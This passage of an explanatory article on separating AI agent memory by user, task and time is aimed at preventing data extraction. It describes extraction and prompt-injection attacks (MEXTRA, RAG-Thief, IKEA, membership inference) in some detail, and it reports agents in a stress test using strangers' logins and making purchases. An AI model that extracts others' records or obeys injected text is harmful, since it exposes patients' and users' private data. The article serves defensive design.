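# Separating AI agent memory by user, task and time to prevent data extraction

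## What an AI agent stores and how it can reach the wrong person

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a web search, in a loop and reading what they return. The term has no settled definition, but *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes agents in much the same way. Many agents also keep a memory of conversations, tool results and notes on earlier work. They draw on it when a later request resembles an old one. Memory saves people from repeating themselves and lets the agent improve with use, but it also means that one person's request can bring up material the agent stored while working for someone else. Memory separation is the attempt to prevent this by dividing what an agent stores, so that each part is available only to a particular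 user, for a particular task or during a particular period.

Early chatbots kept nothing after answering a question, so a filter on the final answer could protect privacy. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, explains why checking only the answer no longer works. Before an agent answers, sensitive data passes through the queries it writes, the rows it gets back, the details it sends to tools and its working notes. Some of that data is stored and can appear in a later session with a different user.

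Suppose two doctors at a small clinic, Rao and Lind, share one agent that can search the patient database. On Monday, Rao asks whether her patient Thomas Hale needs a lower dose of his blood thinner now that his kidneys are weaker. On Thursday, Lind asks the agent for a summary of recent work. He only wants to catch up, but he does not treat Hale and has no right to see Hale's chart.

### One turn of the agent loop

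*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into four stages: retrieve, plan, act and write. Rao's question goes through them like this.

1. Retrieve. The agent searches its long-term memory, meaning the records it keeps outside the model from one session to the next, for items that resemble Rao's question. It also collects the recent steps of the current session.
2. Plan. The software around the model joins the standing instructions, the retrieved records, the tool descriptions and the question into one text. This text is the context window, which is everything the model reads at one step. The model then produces either a tool call or a final answer. Here it produces a database query for Hale's laboratory results.
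3. Act. The agent runs the query. The database returns every test Hale has had in the past year, including an HIV test that has nothing to do with Rao's question.
4. Write. The agent adds the query and the table to the session's history. It may also save a version to long-term memory, sometimes after summarising it.

The table then becomes input for another pass through the same stages. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, which Gao and colleagues put at 5 to 20 per request in common frameworks. But Bolin (2026) notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent, that an agent could make hundreds of calls in a single turn.

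Rao sees one sentence, which recommends a smaller dose. She never sees the table and has no particular reason to think the agent still has it.

### How retrieval chooses records

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) sets out the usual retrieval rule. The memory $\mathcal{M}$ is a collection of records. Each record is a pair $(q_i, s_i)$, where $q_i$ is a past request and $s_i$ is the solution the agent produced for it. When a new request $q$ arrives, the agent retrieves the set

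$$\mathcal{E}(q,\mathcal{M}) = \{(q_i,s_i)\in\mathcal{M} \mid f(q,q_i)\text{ is in the top-}k\}.$$

The function $f$ scores how similar the new request is to each old one, and the designer picks a small number $k$. The agent puts the $k$ best-scoring records into the context window, where the model can use them as worked examples.

Designers measure the similarity between requests in different ways. One agent in the paper, which answers questions about electronic health records, compares requests by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one string of characters into another, and retrieves four records from its memory. A shopping agent retrieves three and compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so two requests can match closely without sharing a word.

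The formula doesn't account for who is asking. If $\mathcal{M}$ holds both doctors' records, Lind's request will retrieve Rao's records whenever they rank among the top $k$. Unless the designer adds a minimum score, the rule returns $k$ records however poor the match, so even a vague request for "recent work" will return cases, possibly Rao's.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, write down the condition that the basic rule lacks:

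$$R(q,\pi,M_t)\subseteq\{m\in M_t : \pi\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the requester, $M_t$ is the memory at time $t$, and $\mathrm{scope}(m)$ is the set of people or programs that may currently read record $m$. Whatever the request, retrieval $R$ may return only records whose scope includes the requester. To apply this condition, someone or something has to decide the scope of every record. Hale's data is also now stored in places other than long-term memory.

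### Where the data stays

The most immediate place an agent stores information is the session history. A context window lasts for one call to the model, and the software rebuilds it each time. As Bolin describes, every new message goes to the model together with the conversation's earlier messages and tool calls. If the clinic runs the agent in one long session on a shared workstation, Lind's request reaches the model with Hale's test results above it, and an accurate summary of recent work will mention them. A new session would prevent this particular leak because the agent would start with an empty history.

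Long-term memory persists when a new session starts. Rao's record contains her question, which names Hale, his drug and his failing kidneys, so the record is sensitive even if the agent never copies anything from his chart. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* makes the same point about clinicians' questions. On Thursday the retrieval rule can place this record in Lind's context window, and the model can repeat it in the summary.

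Tool results may also persist as files or in a cache, which stores earlier answers so the agent doesn't have to run the same query twice. Say the agent saved Hale's table as a spreadsheet in its working folder. When Lind asks about recent work, the agent may reasonably open the newest files, including Hale's spreadsheet. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that a file, unlike a database, usually has no access rules of its own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. A cache can also give one user's results to another if it matches answers to the text of a query and ignores who sent it.

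Developers can remove old tool results from the context window to save space. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes tool-result clearing, which replaces an old result with a short placeholder and keeps the record of the call. In the clinic, clearing would remove Hale's table from the window but leave the query that names him.

Summaries are harder to deal with. When a conversation grows too long, many agents perform compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. According to Isabella He, compaction takes in the user's messages, tool calls, tool results and even earlier summaries. Hale's HIV test could therefore end up in a summary although Rao never saw it. People cannot always check, because the compacted history in OpenAI's Codex now includes an encrypted item. Deleting the original record does not help much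 once a summary exists. Lin and colleagues list places where derivatives of a single item can remain, including dialogue logs, search indexes, shared stores, audit records and the general lessons that some agents draw from experience. Because Lind asked for a summary, the agent will look for an existing one.

### The boundaries between users, tasks and periods

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, defines the scope of a stored item as the user, task, tool, time or group that may use it. The user, task and time boundaries matter most for preventing extraction. A compartment is a part of the agent's stored state that can be read only by a named user, or only during a named task or period.

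The user boundary runs between Rao and Lind, and it is the one that Thursday's summary crosses.

The task boundary separates one person's tasks from each other. On Tuesday Rao asks the agent to draft a letter to an insurer about a different patient. She is entitled to read Hale's results, but they do not belong in that letter. A private store for Rao would not keep them out, because both tasks are hers.

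The time boundary concerns access that ends. Suppose Lind covers for Rao during her week of leave and may read Hale's chart until she returns. Any notes the agent writes on Hale while working for Lind should become unreadable to him when the week ends. Lin and colleagues propose testing such cases by comparing what happens when someone keeps access, loses it, or loses it and later regains it.

*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) argues that isolation has to cover retrieval, consolidation (the merging of several records into one), publication to a wider group, deletion and audit, as well as storage. For example, an agent could store Rao's and Lind's records separately and still mix them when it condenses the week into a single note.

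### Two routes of attack

Lind's summary leaks Hale's data accidentally. In memory extraction, someone deliberately exploits the same weakness to make an agent disclose stored records to a person not entitled to them.

An attacker with a normal user account can extract other people's records by wording requests so that the agent retrieves those records and the model prints them. The attack needs no access to the database or the model's internals. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* reports that the attack recovered dozens of private queries from a health-records agent.

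The other route does not require an account. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a tool result, and the agent follows them. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described this in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues saw that an application that retrieves text blurs the line between data and instructions. They tested the attack on real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that text on a web page could steer the model even when it was invisible to the person viewing the page. They listed data theft among the likely results and noted that an injection could outlast the session if the application copied it into memory.

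Models still receive instructions and data through the same channel, natural language, which Girrens and Wang (2026) identify in *SPA* as the underlying cause of prompt injection.

In the clinic, the hidden text might be in a report from an outside laboratory and instruct the agent to add details of recent patients to its next appointment request. When Rao opens the report, the agent reads records that Rao is allowed to see, then sends them to a booking service that the attacker controls. No doctor has read anything improper, but the data has left in a tool call. Gao and colleagues observe that data can leave this way even without an attacker, since an ordinary appointment request may carry a patient's condition from memory to an outside company. The Frontier Model Forum brief lists three capabilities that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content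 and a way to communicate externally. The clinic's agent has all three, as would almost any useful agent in a clinic.

Extraction differs from memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants content in memory to change what the agent does later. Lin and colleagues classify extraction as a violation of confidentiality and poisoning as a violation of integrity, the requirement that stored information remain reliable. Girrens and Wang give an example of poisoning. On Monday a user asks an agent to fetch an invoice and remember its details, which include an attacker's bank account number. On Tuesday the user tells the agent to pay the invoice. The attacker gets the money without learning any secret, and the attack can work even if the invoice contains no instructions.

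An attacker can also poison an agent's memory in order to extract data. In June 2026 guidance on AI memory, Microsoft describes a hypothetical case in which an assistant reads a shared document containing hidden instructions and at first does nothing unusual. Days later, an unrelated message triggers the instructions. The assistant alters its own memory, and from then on the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. Rules about who may read a record would not catch the planted entry, because it is in the user's own memory, which the user is allowed to read.

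### Non-interference as the ideal

Computer security has a much older and stricter standard for keeping users apart, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer published in 1982 as non-interference. SRI, the research institute whose computer scientists developed the theory, explains that one security domain does not interfere with another if no action in the first can influence what the second sees afterwards.

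The lecture notes in Purdue University's *Noninterference* give the formal version. Take two groups of users, $G$ and $G'$, and any sequence of commands $w$. Let $P_G(w)$ be the same sequence with every command from $G$ removed. Then $G$ does not interfere with $G'$ if, for every $w$,

$$\mathrm{view}_{G'}(w)=\mathrm{view}_{G'}(P_G(w)),$$

where $\mathrm{view}_{G'}$ is what the users in $G'$ can observe. For the clinic, this means running the whole week twice, once as it happened and once without anything Rao did. Lind's screen must show the same thing both times. Language models usually produce their answers with some randomness, so for an agent the sensible reading is that Rao's actions must not change the probability of any answer Lind might get.

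This standard rules out more than copied text. Suppose Lind asks whether the agent has handled anything about Hale, and it replies that it may not share that record. Lind learns from the refusal that a record exists, even though the reply contains no test result. The agent fails the standard because its reply would have been different without Rao's question on Monday.

An agent that learns from its users cannot fully avoid interference between them. Suppose that on Monday the agent's first query failed because the clinic's database stores doses in an unexpected unit, and Rao corrected it. If the agent remembers the correction, Lind's queries will work the first time. This helps Lind with no obvious harm to Hale, but it is still interference, because Rao's correction has changed what Lind sees. Hasan and Vesal (2026), in *AIM*, object to purely individual memory because it holds back general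 knowledge that could improve answers for everyone. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* adds that one user's lesson may be private, or may be irrelevant or wrong for another user. The same conflict between sharing and isolating memory arises within a single user's work. Girrens and Wang note that hiding all earlier state from an agent would protect its planning from planted text, but would also stop it from reusing anything it had found before.

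Designers who want an agent that learns therefore have to permit some interference and decide which kinds. Security engineers call a deliberate, authorised exception "declassification". The correction about dose units would be a reasonable candidate, provided that Hale's name is removed.

Designers have proposed four ways to separate an agent's memory. They can give each user a separate store, confine each task to its own compartment, delete data as soon as a task or session ends, or keep a shared memory and check permissions whenever the agent reads from it. Supporters of these methods disagree about whether separating users stops extraction, whether a language model can decide what may be shared, and how much separation reduces the agent's usefulness.

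## How stored data is extracted when users share one memory

Lind meant no harm when he asked for a summary. Suppose instead that Marsh, a temporary receptionist with an ordinary account on the clinic's agent, wants to find out which patients the doctors have been discussing. She cannot open the patient database or the agent's memory, only type requests and read the replies, which security researchers call black-box access. If the agent stores every user's records in one memory, this access is enough for her to find out.

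### Why a request for earlier material works

When Marsh and Rao share one memory, the same retrieval rule applies to both users' requests, so Rao's question about Hale can appear a few lines above Marsh's request in the context window. Nothing marks the question as Rao's unless the designer adds a label, and the model may not act on that label because it is only more text. The model has no built-in way to track who owns a passage. Developers train it to do what the current request asks, so if Marsh asks it to repeat the earlier examples, it tends to repeat them, including Rao's question.

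*Scalable Data Extraction from Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* identifies this readiness to follow instructions as the weakness. It concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions using passages fetched from a store of documents. The researchers extracted passages word for word from systems built on many models of the time, including Llama 2 and Mixtral, and found larger models easier to exploit.

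According to *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), an extraction request must both cause the system to retrieve sensitive content and get the model to reproduce it. These aims can conflict. If Marsh writes something close to Rao's question, she will probably retrieve Rao's record, but the model will answer with advice about blood thinners instead of repeating the record. If she demands everything in memory, the system will retrieve whichever records score best for that request.

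An attacker can also extract stored data by asking for a summary, which is less conspicuous than demanding that the agent print the text above. A filter can look for such demands, but a clinic would not want to block requests for summaries because people make them routinely. A summary also changes the wording, so a filter that compares the reply with the stored text may find no match.

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) includes a request of this kind in its tests. The researchers plant a random secret in one session and later try to recover it in three ways: by asking for it outright, by asking what the agent recalls about the user, and by imitating a developer's debugging command. They count a success only when the secret appears word for word. This measure works for a password or a patient number, but it would miss a leak that described Hale's kidney trouble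 in different words.

### The MEXTRA experiment

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* calls its attack on a health-records agent MEXTRA, short for memory extraction attack. All users share one memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user with black-box access who wants to collect as many different past queries from it as possible. The attacker knows roughly what the agent is for but not what anyone has asked it.

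Attacks written for document stores tend to fail against agents because an agent's context window holds much besides retrieved records, so a request to repeat "the context" is ambiguous. Many agents also have no step where they simply print text. The health-records agent answers by writing and running a program, and the shopping agent can only search a web shop and click on things.

MEXTRA therefore builds each request from two parts. One part specifies the stored queries, so that the model doesn't return its instructions or tool list instead. The other asks for those queries in a form that the agent's normal workflow can produce, which is the answer to the question for the health-records agent and search text for the shopping agent. A language model then writes many variations of the request, because repeating the same wording would retrieve the same records each time.

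The main test gave each agent 200 stored records and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The attacker sent 30 requests. The health-records agent retrieves four records per request, so 30 requests could expose at most $30\times4=120$ records. The attacker recovered 50 different ones. The paper calls the ratio extraction efficiency:

$$\frac{\text{distinct records extracted}}{\text{requests}\times k}=\frac{50}{120}\approx0.42.$$

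The 50 extracted records are also a quarter of the store. The shopping agent retrieves three records per request, so the attack could extract at most 90. It extracted 26, which is about 0.29 of that maximum (its efficiency) and 13% of the agent's store.

Different requests often retrieve the same record, so some waste is unavoidable. If each request to the health-records agent drew four records at random, 30 requests would return about $200\,(1-0.98^{30})\approx91$ different ones. The real attack got a little over half that many. For the shopping agent, the equivalent figure is about 73, and the attack got roughly a third of that. The attacks may have fallen short because the agents did not carry out some requests, or because some requests were so alike that they kept retrieving the same records. An attacker can reduce this overlap with better-chosen requests.

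### What makes a memory easier to extract

How the memory measures similarity strongly affects how much it leaks. The MEXTRA experiments found that memories searched by edit distance generally leaked more than memories searched by embeddings. Edit distance depends heavily on length, since turning a ten-character text into a hundred-character one takes at least ninety changes. An attacker can therefore reach different records just by varying the length of the requests. Embeddings represent meaning, so thirty requests for old queries tend to retrieve the same few records because they all mean much the same thing. To reach other records, the attacker has to change the subject, for example by mentioning a different kind of product each time.

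An attacker who knows the agent's similarity measure can vary requests to suit it. In MEXTRA, such an attacker extracted more than one who knew only the agent's general purpose.

A larger $k$ exposes more records with each request. Larger stores also leaked more records in total, probably because slightly different requests are more likely to retrieve different records when the store holds more of them. So an agent that has served a clinic for two years would be a better target than one installed last month, even with the same settings.

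*Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026), another version of the paper on planted secrets, found that storing summaries instead of the raw conversation substantially reduced extraction and reduced personalisation only slightly. A summary may drop a random string that has no bearing on the user's needs, but it is less likely to drop the fact that Hale takes a blood thinner, which is what makes the record useful to Rao.

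### Attacks that learn from each reply

MEXTRA's requests are varied but do not depend on earlier replies. Adaptive attacks use each reply to choose the next request. Researchers developed two of the best-known adaptive attacks, RAG-Thief and IKEA, against document stores. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) treats extracting documents as a separate problem from extracting an agent's memory, since documents are external knowledge and memory is a history of interactions. But both are retrieved by much the same rule, so methods of searching a hidden store are relevant to both.

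*RAG-Thief* (Jiang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses each leaked passage to find more. Every request has a search part, which determines what the system retrieves, and a command part, which gets the model to reproduce it. Once a command works, the attacker keeps it and changes only the search part. Designers often split long documents into overlapping chunks, so searching with the end of one leaked chunk helps retrieve the next. Where chunks do not overlap, the attacker uses their own language model to guess the text before and after a leaked passage, then searches with those guesses.

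The tests used stores of 100 chunks. When the attacker did not know the subject in advance, RAG-Thief recovered 51% to 58% of the chunks in collections of medical conversations and emails within 200 requests. An earlier attack, which sent general questions, recovered 16% to 19%. RAG-Thief recovered 69% to 73% of the chunks from the opening chapters of a Harry Potter novel. Jiang and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the story's continuity, which makes the next passage easier to guess, although the attacking model may also have seen such a famous book in training. An agent's memory is more like the medical conversations because it is a set of separate items, but a leaked record would still give Marsh a drug or a diagnosis to ask about next.

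RAG-Thief's commands are easy to recognise. IKEA, which Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Leaks*, developed, has no command part at all. The attacker asks ordinary questions and collects the answers. It begins with a list of concepts related to the store's subject, such as "genetic disorders", and writes a natural question about one of them. If the system declines to answer or the answer is off the subject, the attacker becomes less likely to choose similar concepts again. If the answer is informative, the attacker looks for a new concept close enough to that answer to stay within the store's contents, but as far as possible from the question it has just asked. For a question $q$ and answer $y$, the new concept is

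$$w_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{w'\in W} s(w',q),\qquad W=\{w : s(w,y)\ge\gamma\, s(q,y)\},$$

where $s$ is similarity of meaning and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far each step may go. The attacker also restricts the search to concepts that its language model suggests. It stops following a trail when the questions or answers begin to repeat.

Wang and colleagues ran both attacks for 256 rounds against a system built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They tested input filters, which look for malicious requests and add a warning for the model, and an output filter, which blocks replies that copy too much stored text. The results below are for a store of medical conversations. "Wording recovered" measures the literal overlap between extracted text and the original, from 0 to 1.

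| Defence | RAG-Thief: efficiency | RAG-Thief: wording recovered | IKEA: efficiency | IKEA: wording recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.28 |
| Input filters | 0 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Output filter | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

The input filters stopped RAG-Thief completely but made no real difference to IKEA. A detector that examined whole sequences of requests caught every RAG-Thief attack but only 3% of IKEA's when set to wrongly flag 1% of normal traffic. Wang and colleagues also tried replacing some of the retrieved documents with unrelated ones. On a store of facts about Pokémon, this cut IKEA's efficiency from 0.61 to 0.13, but it also cut the system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 94% to zero.

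The last column of the table shows IKEA's weakness, and *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) excludes this kind of attack because the leaked text is much less faithful to the original. How much that matters depends on what the attacker wants. Marsh doesn't need Rao's exact words to learn that Hale has failing kidneys, but she does need Hale's name, and general questions about kidney disease could return plenty of medical information without identifying anyone. IKEA's results show that an attacker can collect the substance of a store through innocent-looking questions, which is different from recovering a particular person's private details.

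*ADAM* (April 2026) applies adaptive questioning to agent memory. The attacker estimates how the victim's stored data are distributed, then uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to choose the next query. The reasoning is that a query whose result is hard to predict is more likely to return something new. *ALDEN* (2026) uses a similar estimate against document stores. With the clinic's agent, a few replies about heart drugs would suggest to Marsh that the memory holds many such cases. She could then stop asking about the ones she had seen and ask about the areas she knew least about.

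The ADAM attack reached success rates of up to 100%. Some such rates, including the one Wang and colleagues use, measure the share of requests that get a useful reply rather than the share of stored data taken. Wizwand's table of benchmark scores, *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, shows ADAM ahead of MEXTRA on the health-records agent with all four models listed: GPT-4, Qwen2-72B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. These models were already old when ADAM appeared.

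### Testing whether a particular record exists

An attacker who already has a good guess can use a membership inference attack to confirm it by testing whether a given statement is in the store. Suppose Marsh has heard that Hale is on blood thinners and wants to know whether the clinic's doctors have discussed it. The attack gives only a yes or no, but for a medical record that can be enough to reveal the whole secret.

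Chen, Pang and Wang (2026), in *MRMMIA*, developed such a test for chat agents with memory. Asking directly is unreliable because an agent may infer the answer from related records or from general knowledge. Their attack instead asks several questions about separate details of the statement, such as a date, a place or an object, and each time asks the agent how it knows. A second language model scores how well each reply supports the statement. With $K$ questions, the attacker averages the scores,

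$$s=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathcal{M}_r(x,q_i,r_i),$$

where $x$ is the suspected statement, $q_i$ a question, $r_i$ the reply and $\mathcal{M}_r$ the scoring model. If $s$ passes a chosen threshold, the attacker concludes that the record exists. Five questions were about enough, and more added little.

In one example, an agent had stored that a user checked her balance in a credit card app and, separately, that the app sent out special offers. Asked what the user did with the app, the agent replied that she used it to keep up with offers, which no record stated. Asked in a follow-up question what in its memory supported this, it answered that she "likely" received them, reasoning from what such apps usually do. This hedged answer revealed that the earlier statement was a guess. Without the follow-up questions, the attack could not identify any stored records when false alarms were limited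 to 1%.

With them, it identified between 45% and 91% of stored statements at that false-alarm rate, even when the attacker saw only the agent's replies. The share depended on the data and the memory software. Simply asking about the statement identified none. Chen and colleagues also told the agent in its standing instructions not to reveal, confirm or deny any stored detail. With this instruction, the detection rate in one black-box test fell only from 72% to 69%.

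The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and a larger one might follow that instruction better. In the main tests, the attacker also needed the exact statement, which Marsh usually wouldn't have. Chen and colleagues assume that the memory belongs to one user and that the attacker can probe it by talking to that user's agent. Marsh would need access to Rao's account to do this if their memories were separate, but she can do it from her own account if they share one.

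### How far the results apply to current agents

MEXTRA's main results come from GPT-4o, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up is *Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (2026), which rebuilds both of MEXTRA's agents, with 500 records in the shopping agent's memory. It tests ways of replacing private values with placeholders before the retrieved records go to a remote model, but does not count how many records another user could collect.

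Newer models still leak stored data under other attacks. *Is it my preference?* (2026) tested six models from the DeepSeek V4, Qwen3.8 and GPT-5.6 families with an attack that reaches an agent's memory through social messages. The attack caused privacy leaks in 50% to 74% of trials, depending on the model. Two other attacks in the same comparison never succeeded against either GPT-5.6 model. A current model may therefore resist one attack completely and still fail against another, so we can't assume the MEXTRA figures apply to newer models, but we can't dismiss them either. Marsh's success rate against a late-2026 model is unknown.

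The memory in the MEXTRA experiment also stayed fixed during the attack. Many real agents save each request as it arrives, so Marsh's own attempts would be in the store. Because they resemble her next attempt more closely than anything the doctors wrote, they could fill the top $k$ places and push out other people's records. An attacker might get around this by varying the requests more, but the experiment doesn't show how well that would work. Real services can also limit how many requests an account may send. Earlier attacks by users assumed unlimited querying, which Gao and colleagues treat as an upper bound.

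The largest limitation is that every user in the experiment drew on the same 200 records. Gao and colleagues describe separation by user as the main privacy protection in deployed memory systems, including ChatGPT's memory and Mem0, a widely used memory framework. If the clinic's agent searched only Marsh's records when she made a request, none of her thirty attempts could retrieve Rao's question, regardless of the similarity measure or her wording. Text planted in a tool result could still reach Rao's records while the agent was working for Rao. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* also recommends separating users' memories.

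## The case for a separate store for each user

Giving each user a separate store stops extraction at the retrieval step. No matter how Marsh words her requests, the agent will find only her own records.

The main advantage of this design is that it doesn't rely on the model. The filters that IKEA got past had to judge whether a request looked malicious or a reply copied too much. A separate store needs no such judgement, because ordinary software picks the store before the model reads anything. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, argues that any later check comes too late, because the model has already read the secret even if it is removed from the reply. A reviewer who looks only at replies will also miss cases where the model read a secret but didn't mention it. Developers can test the separation without running a model, by assembling the context window for one of Marsh's requests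 and checking it for any of Rao's data.

For long-term memory, separate stores also come close to non-interference. If Rao had done nothing on Monday, Marsh's store would be the same.

### What happens without separation

A shared store exposes other people's records even when nobody is attacking it. *Securing the Agent* (2026) tested services that hold data for several customer organisations (tenants). When the search had no authorisation check, it leaked one tenant's data to another in 98% to 100% of probes.

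In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a shared memory store returned another user's saved login. They used AppWorld, a simulated environment whose 99 users have accounts for shopping, email and payments, and put 763 of those users' past logins into one store. They retrieved notes from it for 414 tasks. In the main configuration, which fetched five notes per task, the results included another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 configurations that varied the search method, wording and number of notes, the figure ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%. Only partitioning the store by user reduced it to zero.

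The agents seldom used the information they saw about other people. With ordinary notes, a DeepSeek model acted in another person's account in none of 60 runs. But in a stress test, So and colleagues replaced one of the user's own logins with a stranger's and presented it as the user's record. All seven models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, then used the stranger's login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed something in the stranger's account in 11% to 43%. In one variant, the note was tagged with its owner's name, but an agent ignored the tag, bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed all nine of the benchmark's checks.

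The stress test was deliberately harsh, and So and colleagues do not offer its rates as an estimate of how often agents misuse logins in practice. It is still a good argument for separate stores, because the same models went from almost never misusing a login to almost always doing so because of what else was in memory and how a note was worded. Few clinics would want Hale's privacy to depend on those details. In 500 runs without any memory, no agent entered someone else's account.

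### Separate stores and filtered stores

Designers can separate users in two ways. A partition gives each user a separate store, so a query sent to Marsh's store cannot reach Rao's. A metadata filter keeps everyone's records in one store, tags each with its owner and adds a condition to every search, such as "owner is Marsh". *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) describes both as common in document retrieval and says both need the authorisation information when the search runs.

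When they work, separate stores for each user and ownership checks on a shared store return much the same records. Priyanka Mudgal and colleagues compared these approaches in MemLeak, a 2026 study of leaks between users of a shared agent memory. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, the leaks occurred because pooled retrieval returned another user's entries. In experiments with synthetic users, Mudgal and colleagues could prevent these leaks by partitioning the store, filtering on ownership or checking each record's owner after retrieval. The result from So and colleagues does not contradict this, because none of their 54 configurations filtered by owner.

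The two designs differ more when a developer makes a mistake. Suppose someone adds a "recent activity" page to the clinic's agent and forgets to limit it to one user's records. With separate stores, the new code has to specify a store before it can read anything, so the likely result is an error or an empty page. With a filter, the same omission returns everyone's records, and the page appears to work. *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026) describes a real case in which a memory tool called AgentMemory failed the benchmark's test of isolation between users. According to a later bug report, the tool's shared search function had left out the filter on agents.

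A filter is safer if the database applies it. With row-level security, an administrator sets the condition once and the database adds it to every query, whichever code sent it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of ways to protect retrieval systems, cites two studies in which moving the check into the database eliminated leaks between tenants. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, recommends the same approach and treats a separate namespace for each tenant as equally good. A namespace is a named section of a database that a query has to specify, so it partitions the data without the expense of running a database for every user.

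Even a filter that never fails can let users slightly affect one another's search results. Keyword search usually gives more weight to words that are rare in the index. If Rao writes twenty notes about an unusual drug, its name becomes less rare, and the order of Lind's results may change even though he never sees her notes. This would rarely matter in a clinic, but it falls short of non-interference. Filters can also make search less accurate. Large stores often find close matches by following links between similar records, and a filter that excludes most records can leave too few links to reach the permitted ones.

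Thousands of small stores are harder to run than one large one, and what the agent learns with one user doesn't help the others. If the clinic wants both doctors to have the correction about dose units, someone has to copy it into both stores or set up a shared one.

### Filtering before and after the search

A filter can run before or after the search ranks the records, and the order makes a large difference. Suppose Lind asks about a blood thinner for a patient of his own, and the agent retrieves five records. These are the five nearest in the shared store:

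| Rank | Stored request | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lower dose for Thomas Hale, whose kidneys are weaker | Rao |
| 2 | Stopping the drug before dental surgery | Rao |
| 3 | Dose for an elderly patient | Lind |
| 4 | Switching from one blood thinner to another | Rao |
| 5 | Bleeding risk after a fall | Rao |

If the filter runs after the search, it removes four of the five results and leaves Lind with one useful record. By then the software has handled four records that he has no right to see. If the filter runs first, the search ranks only Lind's records and returns his five best matches, some of which might have ranked twentieth or thirtieth in the full list.

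With $M$ for the memory, $q$ for the request and $\pi$ for the person asking, the two rules are

$$R_{\text{after}}=\{m\in \mathrm{top}_k(q,M) : \pi\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\},$$

$$R_{\text{before}}=\mathrm{top}_k\big(q,\{m\in M : \pi\in\mathrm{scope}(m)\}\big).$$

Both satisfy Lin and colleagues' condition that retrieval return only records the requester may read, so both would pass an audit of the final results. Filtering after the search discards a larger share of the results as the number of users grows. If the search fetches $k$ records, Lind owns a share $p$ of the store, and ownership is unrelated to similarity, an average of $kp$ records remain after filtering. In a hospital with fifty equally active doctors, $p$ is 0.02, so a search for five records leaves an average of 0.1 and returns nothing about 90% of the time. To give Lind five records on average, the system would have to fetch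 250, of which 245 belong to other people.

Depending on where the filter runs, the rejected records might pass through a debugging log or a second model that reorders search results. In the worst case, they reach the agent's context window with an instruction to ignore them. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports work by Namboothiri (2026) in which filtering after retrieval exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of basic queries. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) credits the same work with the principle that authorisation should come before any component that uses machine learning.

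Late filtering can also leak information through the number of results. If Lind usually gets five records and this time gets one, he can infer that colleagues have asked about something similar.

### Where the identifier comes from

A partition is only as reliable as the identifier that selects it. Suppose the clinic's search tool takes a query and a user's name, and the model fills in both. Marsh could then say that she is typing on Rao's behalf, and the model might enter Rao's name. A hidden instruction in a laboratory report could have the same effect. In either case, the search tool would return Rao's records to Marsh without malfunctioning.

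To prevent this, the software takes the identifier from the login. When Marsh signs in, the server ties her session to her account, and every search from that session carries her identifier. The model writes the query but cannot supply a name. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service that works this way for agents with their own keys. Its gateway looks up the key's identity and discards any identity the caller sends.

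The same rule has to apply when the agent saves a record. In tests by So and colleagues, naming the owner in each note cut misuse of other people's logins from 92 cases to 1 across 305 paired runs. Much of the misuse returned when they put the requester's name on a stranger's login. They conclude that the owner's name must come from an authenticated source, and they treat naming the owner as a second layer of protection behind access control. A model that inferred the owner from a conversation could easily file one doctor's note under the other's name, since the two doctors often mention each other.

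Even a correct identifier may be too coarse. If Rao and Marsh join a group chat with the agent, the request may come from Rao, but both of them will read the answer. Liu points out that a tag for each user cannot distinguish what Rao told the agent in private from what she said in the group. Liu's alternative records who was present when the agent learned a fact. Later, the agent may use fact $F$ in conversation $C$ only if

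$$V(C)\subseteq \mathrm{Aud}(F),$$

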